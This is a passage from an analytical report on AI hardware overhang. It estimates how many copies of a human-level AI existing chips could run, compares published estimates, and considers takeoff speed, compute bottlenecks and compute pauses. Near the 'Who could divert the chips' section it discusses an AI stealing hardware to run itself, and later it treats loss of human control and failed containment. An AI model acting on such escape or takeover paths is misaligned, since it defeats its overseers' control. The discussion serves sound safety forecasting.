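Epoch AI's own figures, which account for memory, batch size and the efficiency of real chips, are far lower. The next table converts tokens into copies by assuming a model as wordy as GPT-5, which would have to generate 28 to 280 tokens per second to keep up with a person.

| Basis | Tokens per second | Copies at 28 tokens/s | Copies at 280 tokens/s |
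|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | 660 billion | 24 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Texts of 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 700 million | 70 million |
| Texts of 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 210 million | 21 million |
| Texts of 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 18 million | 1.8 million |

Counting arithmetic alone therefore overstates the number of copies by a factor of 33 for short texts and about 1,300 for long ones. In the longest case, reading accounts for a factor of 129, because the model reads 128 tokens for every token it writes and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. The remaining factor of ten comes from slow memory, imperfect efficiency and the extra arithmetic that long texts require.

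Memory can also fill up. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a chip's arithmetic units and memory connection can both be underused at once because the chip has no room for more conversations. SemiAnalysis describes the usual remedy, which is to move the key-value caches to ordinary memory or disks and fetch them back when a conversation resumes.

The figures in the lowest row are probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent can usually keep its cache from one step to the next. The earlier estimate for K3 assumed that operators keep the caches, and came to 330 tokens per second per H100-equivalent with texts of 100,000 tokens. At that rate, the same chips would generate 2.6 billion tokens per second, enough for 9 to 94 million copies.

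Counting the rest of the world's chips adds less capacity than their share of total FLOP/s suggests. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), Epoch AI began comparing chips by their memory and their links to other chips as well as their FLOP/s. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, supplies nearly three quarters of the world's capacity to run agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Older and rival chips might therefore add a third to a half to Blackwell's capacity.

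All this fits the earlier range of 0.1 to 10 H100-equivalents per copy. The 40 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide could run between 4 million and 400 million copies, and 40 million is a reasonable central figure. Running around the clock, 40 million copies would work as many hours as about 170 million people working 40 hours a week.

### Why a training cluster can run a crowd

A developer doesn't need the whole world's chips to run a great many copies. The cluster that trained the model is enough, and its size follows from the training run:

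copies = training FLOP ÷ training time in seconds ÷ FLOP/s per copy

If a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster must perform 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The same cluster can run 58,000 copies if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s.

This estimate assumes that the chips are as efficient at running the model as they were at training it. At 40% of peak speed, the training run would take about 145,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips reached only 5% to 30% of peak speed when running the model, the number of copies would fall to between 7,000 and 43,000.

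Training requires so much hardware because a model learns from far more text than any person could read. At the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, reading 15 trillion tokens would take 56,000 years without a break. A cluster that processes them in 100 days works about 200,000 times as fast as a person.

For language models, the size of the model cancels out of the formula. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active weight per token and running takes about 2, so

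copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

If developers train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the hardware could run about 190,000 copies at 28 tokens per second each, or 19,000 at 280. At either speed, the number of copies grows only if developers use more training data or finish training sooner.

Davidson used this method to estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at ten tokens per second. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, because he assumed each generation would have ten times as many weights as the last and train on ten times as much data. OpenAI didn't follow that pattern with GPT-5, whose final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

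The central guess of 10^29 FLOP for training a human-level AI gives about 3 million copies if training takes a year. This is lower than the earlier figure of 8 million because it assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

### Why published counts disagree

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers," with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced 19 trillion tokens a day, based on OpenAI's reported usage and the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents it had for running models. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so this output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's work on METR's tasks, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined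 the two methods to get 7 million.

When Epoch AI instead divided OpenAI's computing power by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, it got only about 100,000 workers. This slightly exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, because the brains would run all day while the digital workers work eight hours. Counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, so the gap is about 20-fold. GPT-5 uses much less computation than a brain on the tasks it can do, but it can't do many of the things a brain can.

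Dean's forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, is more optimistic. In it, the leading company uses about 1 million H100-equivalents in late 2027 to run 600,000 copies of an AI researcher, each at 430 tokens per second. In the summary, Dean rounds this up to about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed.

That is 258 tokens per second per H100-equivalent, a little less than the estimate for K3. The forecast looks so high mainly because Dean counts about 13 tokens per second as one person's thinking. By that measure, the 600,000 copies do the work of about 19 million people. If they used as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same work, they would do the work of 0.9 to 9 million people.

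A developer can also choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. Dean gives an example of 1,000 powerful chips, of a kind that might exist in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. If each chip runs one instance of the model, shared by 440 conversations, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If each instance is spread over ten chips and shared by only ten conversations, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls 15-fold because fewer copies share each reading of the weights. Both speeds assume that the chips reach their full memory bandwidth, so actual speeds would be lower.

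Li and Bye (2026) made the most recent count in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, starting from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits how many AI chips companies can make. They found that the hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. An agent here is a running program, which may do more or less work than one person.

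Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI safety, arrived at a far lower number in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He supposed that the first AI to match top human experts would cost ten times as much per hour as they do. He put an expert's time at $300 per hour. OpenAI was spending about $570,000 per hour on computing when he wrote, and he expected that to reach $15 million within three years. An AI can work about four hours for every hour in a person's working week, so

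$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 experts

These estimates are easier to compare after converting each to the hardware needed to run one copy around the clock at a person's speed. For Greenblatt's estimate, the conversion uses a price of $2 per hour for an H100-equivalent. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had an average of about a million H100-equivalents. That is slightly less than $2 per hour for each.

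| Estimate | Hardware | Published count | H100-equivalents per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, for late 2027 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 copies at 430 tokens/s | 0.05 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 7 million workers on eight-hour days | 0.2 |
| Greenblatt, three years ahead | $15 million of computing per hour | 20,000 experts on normal working weeks | 1,500 |

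The highest and lowest requirements differ by a factor of 30,000 because the authors disagree about how much computing an AI must do to replace an hour of human work, and they have different work in mind. Epoch AI counts tasks that GPT-5 could already do, while Greenblatt wants an AI at least as good as the best human experts. Differences in hardware estimates explain almost none of the gap. Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later counted.

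### The first copies may be few

Greenblatt's argument is the best reason to doubt that a large overhang will exist when human-level AI first arrives. Developers can often get better results from a model by letting it think longer or make many attempts. If that keeps working, some developer will reach human level at an enormous cost per task before anyone can do it cheaply. That developer could barely afford to run the AI at first, and a few copies would use all the available hardware.

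In his work on takeoff, Davidson similarly expected that the first AI able to do every task would need a huge amount of computing, so the AI workforce would start out smaller than the human one.

Sandberg and Shulman argued in 2010 that an AI limited by hardware would arrive with few copies. Their argument would also apply again if each task needed a lot of computing. In the example of the 100-day training run, the cluster of 145,000 H100-equivalents could run only about 100 copies if each copy needed 1,500 of them.

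There is some evidence that people will pay for this kind of use. The researchers who spent $23,000 a day on coding agents were paying nearly $1,000 an hour, about a third of the $3,000 an hour that Greenblatt's figures imply for one expert-level AI.

But more computing helps only if it can supply the missing ability, and for many tasks it may not. At K3's rate, 1,500 H100-equivalents produce about 500,000 tokens per second, enough for about 8,000 parallel conversations working on one person's job. That could work well for finding a mathematical proof or a bug, where a checker can recognize the one good attempt. Parallel attempts seem less likely to help with a decision that depends on judgment, unless the model can identify the best one. A single larger model could also use that much hardware, but it would have to be hundreds of times the size of K3.

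Even if only a few copies can run at first, the number may grow quickly. Greenblatt notes that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained about a year and a half after GPT-4, was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper, a cost reduction of roughly 20-fold per year. He thought AI research would be faster by the time human-level AI arrived, and calculated that a 50-fold reduction per year would turn 20,000 experts into a million in one year. When a reader asked how long copies would remain scarce, he thought three months or less was plausible.

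The threefold yearly saving that this report uses as its central guess would be much slower. If the stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold per year, the number of copies would grow 7.5-fold per year and take about two years to grow 50-fold. So the dispute is partly about what counts as the day the software first exists. There may be almost no overhang on the day of the first expensive demonstration, but there will probably be a large one by the day a copy becomes cheaper than an employee.

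The price of the first human-level work would show which estimate is closer. At $2 per hour, the 40 million H100-equivalents now running would cost $80 million per hour to rent, so

number of copies ≈ $80 million ÷ hourly cost of one copy

If an AI that passed tests like Hong's cost $2 per hour to run, the existing hardware could run 40 million copies of it. At $3,000 per hour, it could run about 27,000.

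### Who could divert the chips

Most of these chips are already in use. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. For long texts, the GB200 and GB300 chips could generate only 500 million tokens per second with a model of K2.6's size, so agents may already need all the available capacity. Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

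This objection to an overhang is weaker than it appears. Customers pay for tokens because they want work done, and a developer with a human-level AI would probably offer it through its existing service. The copies would then run on chips already serving customers, though the customers would decide what most of the copies worked on.

A developer could most easily run copies for its own purposes on its research hardware. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If OpenAI's total grew fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, it now has about 7 million H100-equivalents. The research half could run 3.5 million copies at one H100-equivalent each, and switching it to this use would probably take days. OpenAI might not want to switch all of it, because AIs doing research would also need chips for their experiments. Dean expects that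 in late 2027 the leading company will use 6% of its computing to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments.

Renting more would take longer, but money would not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI puts an hour of a software engineer's time at $50 to $100. A company that could replace that hour with a few dollars of computing could outbid nearly every other customer for chips. Hardware can also move quickly from one company to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI cites reports of Anthropic's spending on computing doubling from about $3 billion to $6 billion in a single quarter.

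If a company with 17% of the world's chips could double its share every quarter, it would have about two thirds of them in six months. Prices would rise steeply as it bought more, and Google and Meta would probably keep their chips for their own models. A government could order companies to hand over capacity, but its legal powers and the companies' cooperation would limit how fast that happened.

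If the weights became public, anyone with enough chips could run the AI without this bargaining. The five leading developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Copies could spread through much of the existing hardware within weeks, under thousands of owners.

Grace considered a scenario in which an AI steals most of the world's hardware to run itself. The totals above are an upper limit for that scenario. Large models need chips with fast links between them, and these are mostly in data centers, where owners would notice that paid work had stopped and could cut the power. Taking a small share unnoticed might be easier, and a small share could run far more copies now than in 2016. By Grace's figures, 1% of the world's hardware could have run two minds then, while 1% of today's AI chips could run 400,000 at one H100-equivalent per copy.

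## How an overhang could shorten the step from human-level to superhuman AI

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from human-level to far above it. Spare hardware could shorten takeoff because a developer could run many copies of its AI on that hardware to do AI research. A million copies would be far more researchers than any AI company employs, and any improvement they made to the software would let the same chips run more or better copies.

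### Why a late arrival could be more sudden

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with an argument that several well-known AI researchers had made. These researchers expected inexpensive computers to match the brain within a few decades and programmers to write human-level software within about twenty years after that, so human-level AI would exist before 2060. Critics mostly disputed the software step, because programmers could have fast hardware and still not know how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg worked out what would follow if the critics were right.

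The argument, as Sandberg sets it out in *Why early singularities are softer*, has two premises. More hardware makes an AI more effective, because its owner can run it faster, run a bigger version or run more copies. More effective AIs can also improve AI faster. If hardware limits when human-level AI arrives, the first such AI leaves little computing power to spare, so takeoff begins at about the pace of hardware growth. If software is the limit, existing hardware can already run many copies, and takeoff can begin very fast.

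So people who think the software is easy should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, and people who think it is hard should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it would be difficult to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

Suppose the hardware a project can afford grows 2.5-fold per year. If someone finds the software just as the project can afford enough hardware to run one copy, it can run only that one. If the software comes five years later, the project can run about 100 copies, and if it comes ten years later, nearly 10,000.

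The argument is weakest in assuming that the software arrives all at once. If slightly worse versions come first, people will already be using much of the hardware to run them, and progress will speed up earlier and more gradually.

Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, summarizes it, Bostrom's formula is

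rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. An overhang can increase optimization power once AIs do the research, and it can lower recalcitrance because adding hardware is an easy improvement. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months or years. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely.

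### Which case the years since 2020 resemble

Recent years look more like the hardware-limited case. In 2010, Sandberg pointed out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Since then, language models have improved fairly steadily as training runs have grown, and the leading developers train on the largest clusters they can build. If Shulman and Sandberg's argument is right, this suggests a gradual takeoff.

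But training fills those clusters, and when it ends, the developer can use them to run copies of the AI, about 3 million by the earlier estimate. Takeoff could therefore be sudden even if hardware was the limit, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

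The change might still be less abrupt than the figure of 3 million copies implies. The developer will probably have spent the previous months running a slightly weaker AI on much the same chips. And if human-level work at first takes enormous amounts of computing per task, as Greenblatt expects, there will be few copies to begin with.

### More copies, faster copies or larger models

Extra copies are the easiest thing to buy with spare hardware, but researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten. In an essay by Greenblatt and Mallen on how AI could become powerful without a huge expansion of chip production, Greenblatt allows for this with an exponent of 0.7:

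research speed ∝ speed of each worker × (number of workers)^0.7

Doubling the speed of every worker doubles the speed of research, while doubling the number of workers makes research only 1.6 times as fast. A thousand times as many workers would make research about 126 times as fast.

This makes faster copies more attractive than their total output suggests. In Dean's example, 440,000 copies produce 15 times as much text as 1,000 copies that are each 30 times as fast, but by Greenblatt's formula they do research only 2.4 times as fast. If the formula's exponent were below about 0.56, the 1,000 faster copies would do research more quickly.

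A larger model might have ideas that no number of smaller models would have. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticizes economic models that treat researchers as interchangeable. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

However, somebody has to train the larger model first. A company can start new copies within hours or days, but a big training run takes months. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how this delay limits takeoff. If each gain in research ability leads to a gain twice as large in the next model, and each new model takes six months, the gains can at most double every six months, however much research the company does in between. More hardware helps only if it shortens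 the six months.

Any step that AI can't speed up has a similar effect. Thorstad gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the parts can go faster and the rest can't:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ speed-up of the other parts)

If AI does nine-tenths of the work 100 times as fast, the whole process becomes 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only make it 10 times as fast.

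### Do experiments hold research back?

A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that comes from better software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats this as one of three possible feedback loops. The other two involve AI designing better chips and producing more of them. Both take longer because they require building and equipping factories.

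The main objection is that AI researchers need chips as well as ideas, because they usually find out whether a training method works by training models with it. A million new researchers would have to share the same chips, and running the researchers would use some of those chips too.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem. With compute and labor both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight,

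pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, extra labor can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. With ρ = −0.2, for example, the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and the pace approaches (½)^(−5), or 32 times the starting pace. With ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of (compute × labor), which has no ceiling.

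| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Epoch AI has made the skeptical case using ρ = −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They often come from industries where the ratio of labor to capital changed only about twofold, while a takeoff might change it a millionfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI workers could also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers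 how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Over the past decade, the biggest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world had enough chips to run fewer experiments of nearly that size. Software kept improving anyway, which suggests an answer to the possible objection that only experiments that large matter.

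That is probably his best reply, because it relies on something that happened. It is evidence against a severe bottleneck, though growth in the number of researchers could have hidden a mild one.

His argument about how much unlimited brilliant researchers could speed up progress is less convincing. He finds it implausible that they would speed it up less than 10 times, since they could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop bad ones early and optimize every program. He may be right, but he assumes these measures would help a lot, which the other side disputes.

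Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In the table, the results for those two values differ only about threefold with 1,000 times the labor, but about fortyfold with a million times. He therefore expects a compute bottleneck to matter mostly in the later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship at AI companies. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages and the companies responded by buying much more of it per employee. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 corresponds to a positive ρ and means that researchers and compute can replace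 each other fairly easily.

They then repeated the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages because the leading models had grown so much. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests the experiments were hard to replace. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

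The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but if the ratio changed over the years, the results could be badly wrong.

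### How fast takeoff might be

Even without a compute bottleneck, progress speeds up only if better software produces further improvements faster than those improvements get harder to find. Forecasters measure this by the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

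In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that the return is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally good AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assume that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

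Such a company needs an overhang from the start. Replacing 1,000 researchers this way takes as much computing as running 900,000 copies at human speed. If each copy needs one H100-equivalent, that is about a quarter of the research hardware OpenAI probably has now. If each needs 1,500, as Greenblatt's figures imply, the company would need more than 30 times the capacity of all the AI chips now running in the world.

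Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress is roughly the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Much of this result depends on how fast software improves at the start. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software improving 8 times as fast would give four years of total progress in a year even if it never accelerated further. The starting speed is based on surveys of researchers and rough models, so it could easily be wrong. The simulation also uses ρ = 0 and assumes that the company never stops to check whether its AIs are safe.

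Tadepalli gets a less certain result by separating two kinds of improvement. AIs must become able to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will slow the research. They must also need less compute to run, or a fixed number of chips will provide less and less compute for each task they can do. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the first kind of improvement and 1.07 for the second. Both must exceed 1, and they did in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the true chance may be lower.

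Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is now to a self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. For progress to sustain itself without more chips or people, each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated.

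The margin is smaller than it looks. The recent rate is already above 15% if the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine points. The threshold is also based on software efficiency tripling each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, as some estimates suggest, and research effort grows no faster than assumed, the threshold falls to about 7%.

Thorstad is skeptical of an intelligence explosion. He points out that ideas usually get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more on research. He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been accelerating. A well-known model from 1960 did this with world population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

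Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the claim that growth will continue until AI is thousands of times more intelligent than people. He accepts that falling research productivity may not prevent a small jump beyond current knowledge. Davidson and Houlden's forecast already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and even three years of progress in one year would be a serious problem if it began at human level. So even if Thorstad is right about the long run, his arguments may give little reassurance about the first year or two.

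Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, now estimates that takeoff at full speed would last about 1.5 years. That period starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. It starts before human-level AI as defined here, so the step from human-level to clearly superhuman AI would take only part of that time.

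Hardware growth continues during that period. In Gan's version of the scenario, the leading company's compute doubles every six months and is 8 times as large by the end. Better AI also makes research 10 times as fast for the same compute, so both hardware and software drive the takeoff.

Burtsev models how limited hardware and electricity could delay the step from human-level to superhuman AI. He assumes that superhuman AI needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and that available computing grows about 28% a year. In one scenario, software alone would allow the step in about 12 years. If the world has 8 times the hardware that human-level AI needs when its software is ready, hardware never becomes the limit. If it has only twice what is needed, the step takes closer to 16 years. If it has three-quarters of what is needed, even human-level AI comes about a year late.

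In this model, an overhang allows a fast takeoff but doesn't cause one. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, software would allow the step in less than six months. Under the same hardware assumptions, that would require about a 90-fold overhang. His numbers are only illustrative, and AI computing has recently grown much faster than 28% a year, so an actual shortage might end sooner.

### A jump without an overhang

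Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI could improve abruptly even if the first human-level AI used most of the world's computing power. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, beyond which a small improvement has very large effects. Intelligence rose gradually from chimpanzee level to human level over many generations, but this was quick by evolutionary standards, and other animals had no time to adapt to it.

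In their example, an AI that barely fits on the world's computers might be smart enough to discover much better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterward, the same computers could run a thousand smarter AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. In their view, there is a lot of room for such improvements, because a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

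The comparison with chimpanzees is only suggestive, but the formula for bottlenecks shows how a threshold could arise. When AI can do 90% of research work, research can become at most 10 times as fast. At 99%, the limit is 100 times. A company could go from 90% to 99% through ordinary improvements, with no large change in benchmark scores, and see most of the acceleration near the end. Extra hardware would increase the acceleration but wouldn't be necessary for it.

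So far, the models' time horizons have risen quickly but without an obvious break in the trend. This is only weak evidence against a threshold, because the important threshold might be the point at which research no longer needs people.

### Why speed adds to the risk

Finding out what is wrong with a new AI takes time. Suppose a company spends three months investigating a model that has behaved strangely. At the recent pace, its newest models will have advanced by three months' worth of progress when it finishes. If three years of progress happen in one, they will have advanced by nine months' worth, and the findings may no longer apply to them. If fixing the fault takes six months, the company will have to either stop development or build several generations of AI that still have the fault.

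*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists conditions that must all hold before a superhuman AI causes a catastrophe. These include people failing to give the AI safe goals and every attempt to contain it failing. A slow takeoff gives people more chances to prevent at least one of the conditions. In a fast takeoff, AI might become too capable to contain while people are still testing their containment methods.

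An overhang also creates a problem because many copies of a model could run at once. If a company starts a million copies, any fault in the model is in all of them. The company could stop the copies on its own machines, but it would have to notice the fault first, and together the copies could do a year's worth of one person's work about every 30 seconds.

Sandberg warned that a sudden takeoff would give a large advantage to whoever moved first, which would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety. Cunningham and colleagues write that a company with a small technical lead could end up with far better AI than its rivals. Lawmakers and regulators would have little time to respond.

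Gan estimates the shortage of time using judgments from the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Reducing the danger from the final model to about 1% per month would take around 17 months of safety research with all of the company's compute, but the company spends only 5% of its compute on safety during the 18-month takeoff. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so the research needed could take far less time or far more.

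Gan distinguishes the danger of moving to a stronger model from the danger of having a model of a given strength in use. A fast takeoff reduces the second danger because it leaves less time at each level. Extra time therefore makes people safer only if they use it to make the next step less dangerous.

The same spare hardware could help with that, since copies of the AI can do safety research too. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that current models already make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But some of this research, such as watching how a model behaves over months of real use, can't go much faster. People would also have to decide whether to trust safety research done by the AIs they were trying to check.

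## What an overhang means for pauses and for limits on computing

If spare chips make takeoff faster, a pause in AI development could do harm, because chips would pile up while developers waited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument briefly in a 2023 essay, copied to a forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at the company thought it safest for human-level AI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. They expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and takeoff slower, "due to less of a compute overhang." *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's own page for the essay, explains that a gradual transition would let people see what each new system does, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes were still fairly low.

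*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, and that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge it. It also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so giving up some early time for a slower takeoff is a good trade. It acknowledges that the supply of computing could jump even without a pause, for example if investors suddenly put in much more money.

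### What a two-year pause would change

Suppose AI compute doubles every six months, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on it has grown. A two-year pause allows four doublings:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times the compute

If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, research resumes at four times its old pace. The square root reflects that each additional chip helps less than the one before. The world's total stock of AI chips has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold per year. At that rate, compute would grow 6.25-fold in two years, and research would resume at 2.5 times its old pace.

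*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes the same two assumptions as the first example and models a takeoff that lasts 18 months without a pause. By Gan's formula, the same progress takes only 6.5 months after a two-year pause. Takeoff then ends in month 30.5 instead of month 18, so the two-year pause delays the end by about one year.

Opponents of a pause are therefore right that takeoff could be much faster afterward. Whether that outweighs the extra year depends on how useful the paused months are. Without a pause, safety researchers have 18 months of takeoff to work in. With one, they have 24 paused months and 6.5 months of takeoff. If all that matters is how much they have learned by the end, the pause breaks even when a paused month is worth

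(18 − 6.5) ÷ 24 ≈ 48% of a takeoff month

A paused month could be worth less than that, because the models available during a pause are weaker than later ones and may not have the same faults. It could also be worth more, because findings stay relevant for longer when the models aren't changing, and some research can't be rushed. A pause that starts just before takeoff, with models strong enough to show the important faults, has a good chance of passing this test, and a better chance than one that starts many years earlier.

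In Gan's model, the two kinds of month are equally useful. The model puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% when two countries race, 27% with a joint pause of 12 months, and 7% with one of 24 months. The inputs are illustrative, and these results assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its takeoff. If the other country's takeoff stays dangerous, the probability with a 24-month pause is 79%.

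In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that each year of safety research lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. He also listed a hardware overhang as something that could raise the risk. By that guess, a two-year pause does net harm only if the larger overhang adds more than about two percentage points of risk, leaving aside other dangers that a safe AI might have prevented in the meantime.

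The size of the overhang also depends on what a pause covers. If it covers only large training runs, programmers can keep reducing the computing needed to run a copy. This report's central rates are 2.5-fold growth in chips and threefold savings from software each year. At those rates, the world could run 56 times as many copies after two years, or about 6 times as many if the pause also stops software research.

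### Would the chips really pile up?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says the argument came too late to matter. He expects human-level AI to run on a gaming PC, so he thinks the world has had an enormous surplus of computing power for years. At this report's central estimate, existing AI chips could already run 40 million copies, and two more years of growth would raise that to 250 million. Takeoff would be abrupt in either case, though the additional copies could still speed it up. Byrnes's reply is weaker if the first copies need a lot of computing power. If each needed 1,500 H100-equivalents, a two-year wait would raise the number of copies from about 27,000 to 170,000, and that difference could matter a lot.

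Governments could also limit chips. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* prefers a pause on the most advanced hardware to a pause on training runs, and thinks a hardware pause is achievable. If chip production stopped when training did, compute would grow only until owners had installed the chips already made, so most of the 16-fold increase would not happen. This would cost more than pausing training alone, because AI companies' customers already want more computing than existing chips can supply.

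Critics of Altman's essay point out that he did the opposite. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call his argument an excuse and say he showed it was hollow by rushing to build far more hardware. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* made a similar criticism, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Altman's conduct doesn't make the argument wrong, but anyone who believes surplus chips are dangerous has a reason to want fewer chips, whatever they think about pausing.

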